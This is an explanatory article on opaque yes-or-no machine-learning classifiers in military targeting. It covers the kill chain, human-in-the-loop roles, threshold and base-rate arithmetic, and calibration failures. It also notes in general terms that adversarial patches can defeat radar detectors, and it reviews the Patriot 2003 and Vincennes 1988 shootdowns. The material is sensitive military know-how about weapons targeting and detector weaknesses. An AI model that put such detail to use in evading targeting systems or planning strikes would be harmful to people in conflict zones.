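# Opaque yes-or-no machine-learning systems in military firing decisions and the human oversight they require

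## How a decision to fire is made and where a machine's answer enters

Armed forces use machine-learning software to sort sensor data such as drone video, satellite images, radar returns and intercepted calls. Some of this software also marks a vehicle as a target or a person as a fighter, or releases a weapon. A yes-or-no output comes with no score, evidence or reason. A system is opaque if its users cannot tell how it reached a particular output. A soldier who gets a yes-or-no output from an opaque system can accept or reject it, but has very little information to check it against. Governments, armed forces, lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether anyone may fire on the basis of such an answer, and about what a person would have to know before doing so.

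A strike is rarely one decision by one person, so the effect of a machine's answer depends heavily on where in the process it arrives. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* treats targeting as a function of command, to which intelligence analysts, planners, operators and military lawyers contribute. Other armed forces divide the work differently, but the American doctrine is public and unusually detailed.

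### One strike, step by step

Suppose a surveillance drone films a truck at the edge of a town, and the truck may be carrying a missile launcher. American forces would work through six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

In the find step, sensors pick up the truck and analysts judge whether it deserves a closer look. Under *JP 3-60* (2018), the targeting doctrine that the US services share, they can treat the truck as a potential target that needs quick action, pass it to the staff who plan slower strikes, discard it, or enter it on the no-strike list. They can also class it as unknown and keep looking.

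In the fix step, staff at the air operations centre, the headquarters that runs the air campaign, turn more sensors on the truck to establish what it is and exactly where it is. If that means pulling a drone off another task, the air commander may have to agree. Staff must reach positive identification, which means an identification based on observed characteristics of the target, such as its appearance or electronic emissions. Sensor crews then track the truck continuously. If they lose it behind a building, they go back to the fix step, and perhaps to the find step, since the truck that reappears may be a different one.

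Most of the legal and command work happens in the target step. Operations staff check the truck against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. They estimate the harm to nearby people and buildings and choose a weapon. Then they seek approval for the engagement, meaning the use of a weapon against this target. The joint force commander, who heads the operation, can approve it or delegate that authority to the air commander, who can pass it down to the director of the operations centre or the chief of its combat operations staff. When the expected harm to civilians exceeds set limits, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

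In the engage step, a crew must receive and understand the order, and they keep checking the identification in case the scene changes. In the assess step, analysts look at the damage and may recommend a second strike. A single armed drone can carry the sensors and the weapon for all six steps, with a much shorter approval process, so the steps need not involve many people or much time.

Rules of engagement are the orders that set out when, and within what limits, a force may fight. Positive identification establishes that the truck is a missile launcher, while the rules of engagement determine whether this crew may fire at it in this place and under these conditions. The U.S. Air Force separates identification into three levels: whether an object is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type it is; and, where possible, its intent. A machine's "yes" could answer any one of these questions, and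 calling the object a "target" doesn't make clear which one.

NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, notes that the United States defines a target partly by the function it performs for the enemy. A camera can show launch tubes but may not show whether the launcher works or whether its crew abandoned it last week. According to American doctrine, staff often have to infer function because they cannot observe it.

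This process can take days or minutes. In deliberate targeting, staff have time to put the target into the air tasking order, which normally covers 24 hours of flying and takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare. Planners brief the joint force commander on why they chose each target. The commander approves, rejects or amends the list, and authority to engage then passes to the crews. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up too late for the order, as the truck does. The steps are essentially the same, but staff may have to finish them in minutes and do several at once. Planners can schedule strikes on most mobile targets, and a fixed target can come to light too late, so mobility doesn't determine which process applies. The U.S. Air Force accepts that haste adds risk, including risk to civilians, because staff have less time to coordinate and to analyse how a weapon will behave. A fast answer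 from a machine is most attractive in these cases, when a person has the least time to check it.

International humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in armed conflict, imposes three duties on attackers, however quickly they act. Distinction requires them to direct force only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. A correct "launcher" label helps with distinction but contributes almost nothing to judging proportionality, which depends on who is nearby and what the strike would gain. *JP 3-60* rules out deciding a strike that may harm civilians "solely through a mechanistic or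 numeric process".

### From sensor data to a verdict

Computers have helped with these steps for decades, mostly by following rules that programmers wrote. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Anyone can read the formula, and the same input always gives the same output. Nobody writes such a formula for what a missile launcher looks like, so developers fit a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to a large set of examples.

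Training begins with images that people have labelled "launcher" or "not launcher". Each image is stored as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. The classifier multiplies and adds these numbers, using many adjustable weights, to produce a single number, z. A standard formula, s = 1/(1 + e^−z), then turns z into a score between 0 and 1. If z is 2, for example, the score is about 0.88. The software compares each score with the human label and computes a penalty. For a real launcher the usual penalty is −ln(s), so a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.30. The software shifts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this process over the whole collection many times.

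In the field, the system applies the same arithmetic to the drone's picture of the truck and produces a score. A final line of code compares that score with a threshold and outputs "yes" if the score is higher. A truck that scores 0.88 is therefore labeled a target if the threshold is 0.8, but not if it is 0.9. Whoever set the threshold chose which errors to tolerate, but the "yes" doesn't show what threshold they chose.

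The procedure also doesn't produce a reason. A modern classifier may have millions of weights, and none of them has to correspond to a launch tube or a set of wheels, so engineers who can read every weight may still be unable to explain why one truck scored 0.88 and another 0.6. The score also depends on which scenes the developers happened to collect. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) discuss the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose targeting software reportedly trained on more than 800,000 image frames. They point out that this is little more than nine hours of film at cinema speed, and they doubt that it is enough for a weapon meant to kill the people inside a vehicle. Running time is a crude measure, since one picture of an unfamiliar tank in fog may teach the software more than another minute of the same tank in sunshine, but a buyer can't tell from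 the frame count alone how varied the pictures were.

### Advice, classification, trigger

The verdict can reach a person as advice from a decision-support system, which is software that gives information or recommendations to someone who then decides. Such software can enter at nearly every step, whether to flag the truck, identify it, or propose a weapon to use against it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares this software with autonomous weapons and finds, among other differences, that its errors lead to harm less directly. If the software labels a water tanker as a launcher, the tanker's driver is harmed only if a person acts on the label. How much this protects the driver depends on that person, and Blanchard and Bruun warn that someone who relies too heavily on the software can end up passively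 approving its recommendations.

In a defensive weapon, the machine's answer comes closer to the moment of firing. The Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems, which the US military deployed in the 1980s, can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switch that function on. The system classifies a radar track as hostile, and the engagement goes ahead unless someone stops it. Operators no longer approve each shot, and they may have only seconds to stop a wrong one. The original versions of Patriot and Aegis did not use machine learning. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes their software as expert systems, which apply rules drawn from human specialists. An engineer could therefore, in principle, read the rules behind their terse and very fast answers.

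An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention, so a "yes" from its software triggers the attack even when that "yes" is wrong. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) gives two examples. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect and attack enemy radars since the early 1990s. The V2U, a Russian munition that circles an area before striking, appeared in February 2025 and can reportedly use AI to pick out and attack targets with no radio link to an operator. A commander still chooses the area, the time and the kind of object the weapon may attack, but does so before anyone has looked at the particular object it will hit.

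The debate commonly uses three phrases for these placements. A human is *in the loop* when no weapon fires at a target until a person approves, as when software only advises. A human is *on the loop* when the weapon engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as with air defence in automatic mode. A human is *off the loop* when nobody approves or supervises the individual engagement after activation.

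American policy uses different terms. Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with its operator-supervised autonomous weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An "autonomous weapon" in the American sense may therefore have a person watching it. The Pentagon's governing directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". It does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often cite such a rule. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, says no such requirement exists. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, which seems to leave out much decision-support software.

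These labels describe how a force uses a weapon at least as much as how engineers built it. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call on each target, which would put the human in the loop. Jamming can also change the human's role during an attack. Ukrainian firms sell "last mile" modules that let a drone complete its strike after it loses contact with the pilot. The software may only have to follow a vehicle the pilot has already picked out, but if it must find that vehicle again among several, it is selecting a target with nobody supervising.

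Even a clear human approval can become ambiguous if the target changes before the weapon arrives. Just Security describes a hypothetical commander who sends a drone swarm against a specific tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. The formation has scattered by the time the drones arrive. The Pentagon's definitions do not settle whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it. An onboard classifier could answer "tank" correctly every time without resolving that question.

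### The bare verdict as a limiting case

Most fielded tools show their users more than a yes or a no. In the support systems that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe, users build their own dashboards and reports. An air defender sees possible threats and the units that could intercept them, and an artillery officer sees likely threats, their priority and a suggested unit to engage each one. Lavender, the Israeli software that recommends people as targets, gives each person a risk score and ranks them, according to Wood and colleagues, who rely on press interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. The American software company Palantir advertises a feature that lets users of its MetaConstellation platform query a recommendation in ordinary language.

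The pure yes-or-no output is thus partly a limiting case. Removing everything except the verdict makes it easier to work out what other information a responsible person would need. It also fairly describes some real situations. In an autonomous weapon, nobody reads even a score, and when an operator does see more than the verdict, the extra material may not include a reason. A score of 0.88 or a place near the top of a list shows how strongly the classifier responded, but not what in the picture it responded to.

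Detail can also be lost as information passes from one person to the next. An analyst may work from video, a score and a page of notes, while the crew at the end of the chain gets a set of coordinates and an order. American planners knew about this problem before they had machine learning. According to *JP 3-60*, unit planners do significantly better work when they receive the reasoning behind their orders.

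## What a yes-or-no output leaves out

The software computes a score and compares it with a threshold, but leaves both out of the "yes" or "no" it shows a soldier. Some of the information the soldier lacks is unrecoverable. The rest may be in a classified file, or a few added lines of code may be enough to display it. What an armed force can do about the missing information depends on which of these cases applies.

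### Where the opacity comes from

The learned weights are the hardest cause of opacity to remove, because nobody can read them as reasons, and testing only partly makes up for that. Engineers can list the ways rule-based software might fail and check them. But Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organisation TNO point out in *Beyond Benchmarks* that nobody can try a vision classifier on every possible picture, so testers have to judge it by its behaviour on a limited sample.

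A screen that shows only the verdict adds to the model's opacity, and designers can fix that by showing more. An engineer who can't explain why the truck scored 0.88 can still display the score, the threshold, the picture, when a drone took it, and how often objects with similar scores turned out to be launchers in tests. Even a system with readable rules can be opaque to its operators. The early Patriot ran on such rules, but a crew that saw only "hostile" couldn't tell how the rules had produced that label. A narrow radio link or an operator with five seconds to act can justify a sparse screen, but the sparseness is still a design choice rather than a limit of machine learning.

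Designers can also hide information by merging steps. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) raises this in its comments on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. One system may produce a single output from several analyses that people used to handle separately. The user then decides only whether to rely on the system.

Secrecy keeps outsiders from examining either the model's weights or the operator's screen. In the podcast *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), the American law professor Ashley Deeks uses the term "double black box" for governments' use of software that its own users can't explain inside a process that the public can't see. Deeks argues in a Just Security article, also titled *The Double Black Box*, that this weakens every check on the executive. A legislator who already struggles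 to learn what an agency did must now also work out what the software contributed. During the 2026 war with Iran, senior members of the House Armed Services Committee did not clearly understand how the US military was using AI, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. Their chair, Mike Rogers, told NOTUS "I'm not looking for detail like that", so secrecy was not the only obstacle.

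People inside government face the same barrier, since officials see only the classified material their own work requires. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, notes that government lawyers will have trouble tracing the data behind a system, especially if a private contractor trained it. The Brennan Center, an American legal institute, warns that the military itself finds it hard to inspect proprietary targeting algorithms for biases that lead them to misidentify civilians. Governments can choose to lift some of this secrecy. Patel gives the example of the American court that oversees foreign surveillance, where officials have declassified parts of the rulings and outsiders can now judge much better whether the agencies followed the rules.

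*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016), an earlier analysis of systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, also distinguished opacity due to secrecy from opacity due to the nature of machine learning, and named technical illiteracy as a third cause. The third applies to soldiers too, since putting 0.88 on the screen achieves little if a soldier doesn't know what the number measures or why the software turned it into a yes.

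### The judgment inside a threshold

Let p be the probability that the truck is a launcher. Assume for now that the software's scores are calibrated, meaning that nine in ten of the objects it scores at 0.9 really are what the label says. A wrong yes, or false positive, might kill the driver of a water tanker, while a wrong no, or false negative, might leave a launcher free to fire on a town. Let C_FP be the harm from a false positive and C_FN the harm from a false negative.

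A yes is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. A no is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Yes is the better answer as long as it costs no more than no:

(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

Collecting the terms in p gives the threshold:

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a wrong yes is 99 times as bad as a wrong no, the threshold is 99/100, or 0.99. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5. Any threshold also implies a ratio between the two harms, even if nobody wrote it down. Setting the threshold at 0.8 means treating a wrong strike as four times as bad as a missed launcher, or at 0.9, nine times as bad.

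Whoever set the threshold therefore made a moral choice about whose lives to put at risk, perhaps without seeing it as one. A programmer might simply have raised it until the number of alarms became manageable. The operator never sees the ratio that the threshold implies, and so has no chance to object to it.

A yes-or-no output also leaves out how close the decision was. With a threshold of 0.99, trucks that score 0.991 and 0.9999 both get a yes, while a truck that scores 0.989 gets a no despite being almost indistinguishable from the first. About nine in a thousand trucks like the first are not launchers, compared with one in ten thousand like the second. If a missed launcher counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong strike as a loss of 99, the expected losses for the first truck are nearly equal, at 0.89 for a yes and 0.99 for a no. For the second truck, they are 0.01 and 1. A commander with a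 spare drone would probably want another look at the first truck but might not bother with the second.

The formula allows only two answers, whereas American doctrine lets staff class an object as unknown and keep looking, which often does less harm than a wrong yes or a wrong no. It also treats the harm from each kind of mistake as fixed. A wrong strike beside a market is far worse than one on an empty road, yet the same threshold applies to both unless someone changes it. *JP 3-60* forbids deciding by numbers alone when civilians are at risk, so the formula is more useful for showing what a threshold assumes than for deciding when to fire.

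Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) analyses this trade-off for an alliance that votes on whether to retaliate. A false positive in this case means retaliating after an accident or against the wrong country. An alliance that needs fewer votes to act will respond to more real attacks but also to more false alarms.

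### How many of the yeses are right

Suppose software screens 10,000 people for signs that they are fighters. It flags 90% of the real fighters and, wrongly, 5% of everyone else. If 100 of the people are fighters, it flags 90 of them and 495 of the other 9,900, so only 90 of the 585 yeses, or about 15%, are right. If 5,000 are fighters, the same software produces 4,500 right yeses and 250 wrong ones, so about 95% are right.

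| Fighters among 10,000 people | Right yeses | Wrong yeses | Share of yeses that are right | Share of all answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15.4% | 95.0% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 94.7% | 92.5% |

Both rows describe the same software, but they differ in the base rate, the share of real targets among everything the system examines. The last column shows why a quoted accuracy figure is of little use by itself. A seller could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy in the population where most of the flagged people are not fighters, and accuracy is slightly lower in the population where nearly all of them are. In the first population, a program that answered "no" to everyone would be 99% accurate.

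By Bayes' rule, if the base rate is π, the detection rate is s and the false-positive rate is q, the share of yeses that are right is sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π)). At a given base rate, this share depends only on the ratio s/q, which is how many times more likely the software is to flag a real target than someone who is not one. In the example, the ratio is 0.90/0.05, or 18. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which examines tools for predicting violent crime, calculates that at a base rate of 1% the ratio must reach 99 for half the flags to be right. It puts the ratio for COMPAS, a well-known American tool of this kind, at about 4.3. For 99 in 100 flags to be right at that base rate, the ratio would have to be 99 × 99, or 9,801. Software that detects 90% of fighters could then wrongly flag only about one in every 11,000 people who are not fighters.

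The base rate depends on whom people choose to have the software examine. It rises when analysts first narrow the search to men filmed beside a rocket launcher, and falls when staff run the program over a whole city because it is fast and cheap. That drop matters for any software that scores individuals, as Lavender reportedly does. Requiring more evidence before flagging someone helps up to a point. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models systems that flag people who match several suspicious attributes. In its model, requiring more matches quickly reduces the number of innocent people flagged, but beyond a certain number it also misses real targets, and the share of flags that are correct then improves more slowly or levels off.

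An accuracy figure may also be out of date by the time anyone relies on it. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, warns that advertised success rates can mislead because some systems keep learning from new data, which changes their error rates. A buyer would need to know the detection rate, the false-positive rate, which version was tested and on what population, and a claim of "accuracy" doesn't include any of these.

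### What the yes affirms

These calculations assume that everyone agrees on what counts as a right answer. A yes can refer to an object's type, its legal status or permission to fire, and it can be right about one and wrong about another. "Yes, that person is carrying a rifle" may be true of a police officer, and the ICRC warns that biased outputs could put people who carry weapons legitimately at greater risk. "Yes, that person is a fighter" may have been true until the fighter surrendered. "Yes, you may fire" also depends on the rules of engagement, the commander's approval and the civilians nearby, most of which do not appear in a picture of the target.

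Research on automatic target recognition mostly concerns what type of object is present, and sometimes only whether one is there. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) surveys work with synthetic aperture radar, which can image the ground at night and through cloud. It divides the task into detection, which finds places in a large image where a target might be, and classification, which assigns a category such as "oil tanker". A yes from a detector means only that something is there. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested commonly used detectors on new military footage and merged tanks, cars and vans into one class called "vehicle". This was a sensible way to compare models trained on civilian pictures, but it meant that a yes was scored as equally correct for a family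 van and a T-72 tank.

More complex outputs combine several claims, and reducing such an output to "yes" hides the fact that there was more than one. The ICRC gives the example of a system that reports with 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank which poses a threat, and recommends long-range artillery as the best response. The vehicle may be a friendly tank, an enemy tank that poses no threat, or a threat that another weapon would deal with at less risk to a nearby village. It isn't clear which of these claims the 85% covers. If the four claims were independent and each had an 85% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 52%.

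Software that learns categories can also extend one object's status to everything that resembles it. Viveros Álvarez imagines a case in which enemy fighters use a single school bus and the software then treats all school buses as legitimate targets. The software would recognise each bus correctly but would wrongly apply a fact about one bus on one day to every school bus.

Some of this confusion starts with the labels in the training data. Two analysts will usually agree on whether a vehicle has tracks, but may well disagree on whether a pattern of phone calls belongs to a fighter. If six in ten analysts say "fighter" and the developers record only "fighter", training pushes the score for such cases towards 1, although 0.6 would better reflect the analysts' opinion. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) identifies ambiguous labels as a source of calibration error that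 earlier work had not addressed.

### When scores stop matching reality

The threshold formula needs calibrated scores, but a network's raw scores often aren't calibrated. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) studied a network that classified pictures by whether they contained a vehicle, and found that its scores were too close to 0 and 1. Engineers can correct this by comparing scores with the true answers on a set of labelled examples and fitting a curve that converts raw scores into calibrated ones. A raw 0.99 might become 0.9, for example. The correction is reliable only while new cases resemble the labelled examples.

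A change in the base rate alone can make a calibrated score wrong. Suppose engineers calibrate the software on data in which half the trucks are launchers, so that a truck scoring 0.99 has a 99% chance of being a launcher. A unit then uses the software in a region where one truck in 100 is a launcher. Even if launchers and ordinary trucks look the same as they did before, a truck scoring 0.99 now has only a 50% chance of being a launcher, but the screen still shows "yes" because the threshold hasn't changed.

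An experimental US Air Force target-recognition program proved severely overconfident in 2021. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well in perfect conditions, but its performance collapsed after a subtle change. It estimated its success rate at about 90%, while the real figure was nearer 25%. Air Force Times quotes Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, as calling it "confidently wrong". Someone might set a threshold of 0.9 because they consider a wrong strike nine times as bad as a miss. If the program's figures applied to its yes outputs, that threshold would in practice have allowed about three wrong strikes for every right one.

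Recalibrating for new conditions is hard because the labelled examples usually come from the old ones. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) found that existing methods for moving a network into a new, unlabelled setting rely on data from the original setting and so overestimate how accurate the network will be. Even successful recalibration doesn't restore a detector's lost ability to detect objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two studies of detectors for road scenes. In one, a detector's errors on unfamiliar data were mainly missed objects. In the other, recalibration made the scores more trustworthy in fog, but the detector still located objects less well. Both studies set their thresholds on data like the training data, so neither could guarantee a miss rate in the new conditions. A bare "no" is therefore ambiguous too, since an operator can't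 tell whether the road is empty or the software is failing to detect what is on it.

Test scores for recognising vehicles in radar images can be very misleading. Researchers have measured progress for more than 25 years on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, and modern networks identify the vehicle correctly in about 99% of the images. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the centre of every image, where the vehicle sits, and trained a network on the thin frame of ground that remained. The network was still right 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The training and test images share much of their background, so a network can score well by learning the ground.

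Shaya then used ATRNet-STAR, a newer and far larger collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle in several settings. A network trained in two simple scenes got 96.8% right on other images from those scenes, but only 22.8% on images from a factory, a city and a wood. Hiding the background raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors. A model that had first trained on about 180,000 radar images did no better in the new scenes. Accuracy also fell when the radar angle changed. Networks trained at a single angle got 83% to 89% right at that angle, but averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), by the collection's creators, had already reported that they knew of no good method for handling such changes.

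Telling 40 vehicle types apart is harder than answering one question about launchers, and guessing would score only 2.5%, so these percentages don't directly show how accurate a weapon would be. Shaya also gave the network images of most vehicle types at the test angle but left out a few types. At a gap of 45 degrees, it identified only 9% of the images of the missing types, compared with 22.4% when it had no images of any type at that angle. It mostly assigned those images to the types it had been given at that angle. This is still troubling for targeting, because a system could similarly mistake an unfamiliar civilian truck for a familiar military vehicle.

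Results from ordinary cameras are also uneven. Alblas and colleagues ran a general-purpose image model on vehicles cropped from three public videos from Ukraine. It classified 81% of the vehicles correctly in one video, 88% in another and 45% in the third. A single average would have hidden the poor result in the third. The best detector that Liezenga and colleagues tested approached 30% average precision, a measure that combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct. Neither team had trained its models on military footage of this kind, so the results are better evidence about borrowed civilian software than about purpose-built systems. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on footage from the intended setting is still crucial.

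*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, describes a failure in Maven, the US military's main program for finding objects in drone and satellite imagery. Maven's image recognition had been trained mainly on data from Afghanistan, and it proved of little use for monitoring refugee movements after Russia invaded Ukraine. The military fixed this by adding satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. That was possible only after someone had noticed the problem and collected new images, and a unit that receives only yes-or-no outputs is badly placed to notice such a problem.

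Outdated records can make a verdict wrong even when the image is new and the classifier works. A system may correctly match a building to an entry in a target database that nobody has updated since the building changed use. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting, describes ageing American target databases and a missed note that identified one target in Iran as a school. Some targeting experts hope that automatic checks against public maps could flag suspect entries for a person to review.

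Unlike fog or unfamiliar terrain, an enemy adapts to a classifier. The ICRC expects opposing forces to behave in deliberately deceptive ways that quickly make training data obsolete. In the experiments in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), a patch designed to disrupt radar detection caused missed targets, false alarms and lower scores, and it worked against more than one detector design. An operator who could see the scores might notice them falling across a whole area and suspect interference. With only a yes-or-no output, the operator would see nothing unusual until enough scores had crossed the threshold to change the answers.

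## Air defence: machine classification with seconds to object

Air-defence crews have acted on brief machine-generated labels since the 1980s, sometimes with a minute or less to object. Official inquiries have reconstructed several of their worst mistakes, so air defence is a good place to test whether being able to veto a shot amounts to controlling it. The Patriot and Aegis systems in these accidents ran on programmed rules, not machine learning, so investigators could find the rule that mislabelled an aircraft and say how to change it, which they could not do with learned weights. The crews' experience applies more directly to machine learning, because a bare label is equally unexplained whether it comes from a written rule or a trained network.

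Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare the settings of the two systems. In the most manual setting, operators label each radar track, the plotted path of one object, as friendly, unknown or hostile. The software can do this labelling instead, using the object's position, speed, electronic emissions and response to identification signals. In semi-automatic engagement, the software also picks out the threats, but a person must fire. Only automatic engagement limits the crew to a veto, because the system fires unless someone stops it. A crew that has to fire the missile itself should have more control.

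### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and allied forces used Patriot against ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the public summary of a classified report by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. But batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

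At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, one of these batteries shot down a British Tornado strike aircraft that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams (Ministry of Defence, *Operations in Iraq*). The ministry's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The Tornado had begun its descent when the battery's radar picked it up. A symbol on the battery crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification signal, got no reply and fired. They had about a minute to decide, and their self-defence rules permitted the shot.

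The crew checked using identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radar station sends a coded signal and a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a failed power supply that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send signals in Mode 4, which is encrypted, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler mode that all the coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a power failure might also have disabled the Tornado's Mode 1 replies. The lack of a reply was also one of the software's criteria for labelling an object a hostile missile, so the same fault helped to produce the label and then seemed to confirm it when the crew checked.

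In that minute, the crew had little access to other information that could have exposed the mistake. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could contact battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and lacked a wider picture of the surrounding air traffic. The software's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado fitted them. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

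Waiting might have saved the Tornado, since the software would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Register (2004) quoted a description of the American troops as inexperienced, whereas the published summary calls the crew fully trained. Their training had concentrated on generic threats and neglected Iraqi threats and false alarms, so more of that training would probably not have prevented the loss.

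On 2 April, two Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, an American pilot whose F/A-18C was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, according to The Register. The Defense Science Board says that the system classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile, so White's must have been the one classified as a ballistic missile. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that in a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response. The Board's summary adds that the Americans had mistaken the battery for an enemy one.

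The Board still judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Board was confident that at least eight of these engagements succeeded. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days. The two mistaken shootdowns were therefore very rare, at one per 20,500 sorties, but they made up two of the 11 engagements the Board describes, or 18%. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, and at that base rate even very rare mistakes account for a noticeable share of the shots.

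The Board called for Mode 4 IFF, which had already performed badly in many exercises, to be repaired, and for safe return corridors for aircraft. It also wanted air-defence systems to share data better and operators to have more control, supported by new displays, software and training. The crew that fired on the Tornado already had the final say on firing, so extra authority without that support would have changed little. The British recommendations dealt mostly with aircraft and airspace. The commander who reviewed the inquiry added that every aircraft should test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit should show a warning for every type of IFF failure. With either measure, Main and Williams could have learned of the fault in time to follow the procedures for flying without IFF.

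### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, fifteen years before the Patriot shootings, the American cruiser USS Vincennes, equipped with the Aegis air-defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. Unlike the Patriot crews, who accepted a wrong label, the Vincennes crew had accurate data but came to believe something different. In the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's testimony with second-by-second recordings from the ship's computers.

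The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian civil and military aircraft shared, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. An operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every track from Iran. The ship's identification supervisor then saw a Mode II code that Iranian F-14 fighters used, and reported the code and a possible F-14 over the ship's internal circuits. The supervisor's equipment was probably still set to the airfield's range, because the setting did not follow the airliner automatically, and it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's main tracking system recorded only a Mode III code for the flight, which airliners transmit but military aircraft can also use.

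According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the officer coordinating air defence had a sailor look for the flight in the published schedule. The sailor found nothing, partly because the room was dark, the airports were in different time zones and the plane had left late.

The Mode II code had appeared briefly and never returned, but the air-defence team remained convinced that the plane was an F-14. One officer said that the aircraft might be commercial, and Captain Will Rogers acknowledged this by raising a hand. In the last half-minute before Rogers decided to fire, a sailor reported that the aircraft was losing height, though the recordings show it climbing steadily. The large displays in front of Rogers could not show altitude in real time. His main air-warfare adviser's console did, but the adviser passed on the reports without looking at it. Navy medical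 experts suggested that the sailor, under stress, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack the crew already expected.

Rogers turned the firing key about seven minutes after the radar first detected the plane and about four minutes after hearing of a possible threat.

Later accounts say that Aegis identified the plane correctly. In 1988, Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that the investigation blamed the operators and cleared the system. Kahn and colleagues (2024) write that Aegis identified the plane as a civilian aircraft. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) adds that the crew rejected this output and presents the case as an example of algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice more than its reliability warrants.

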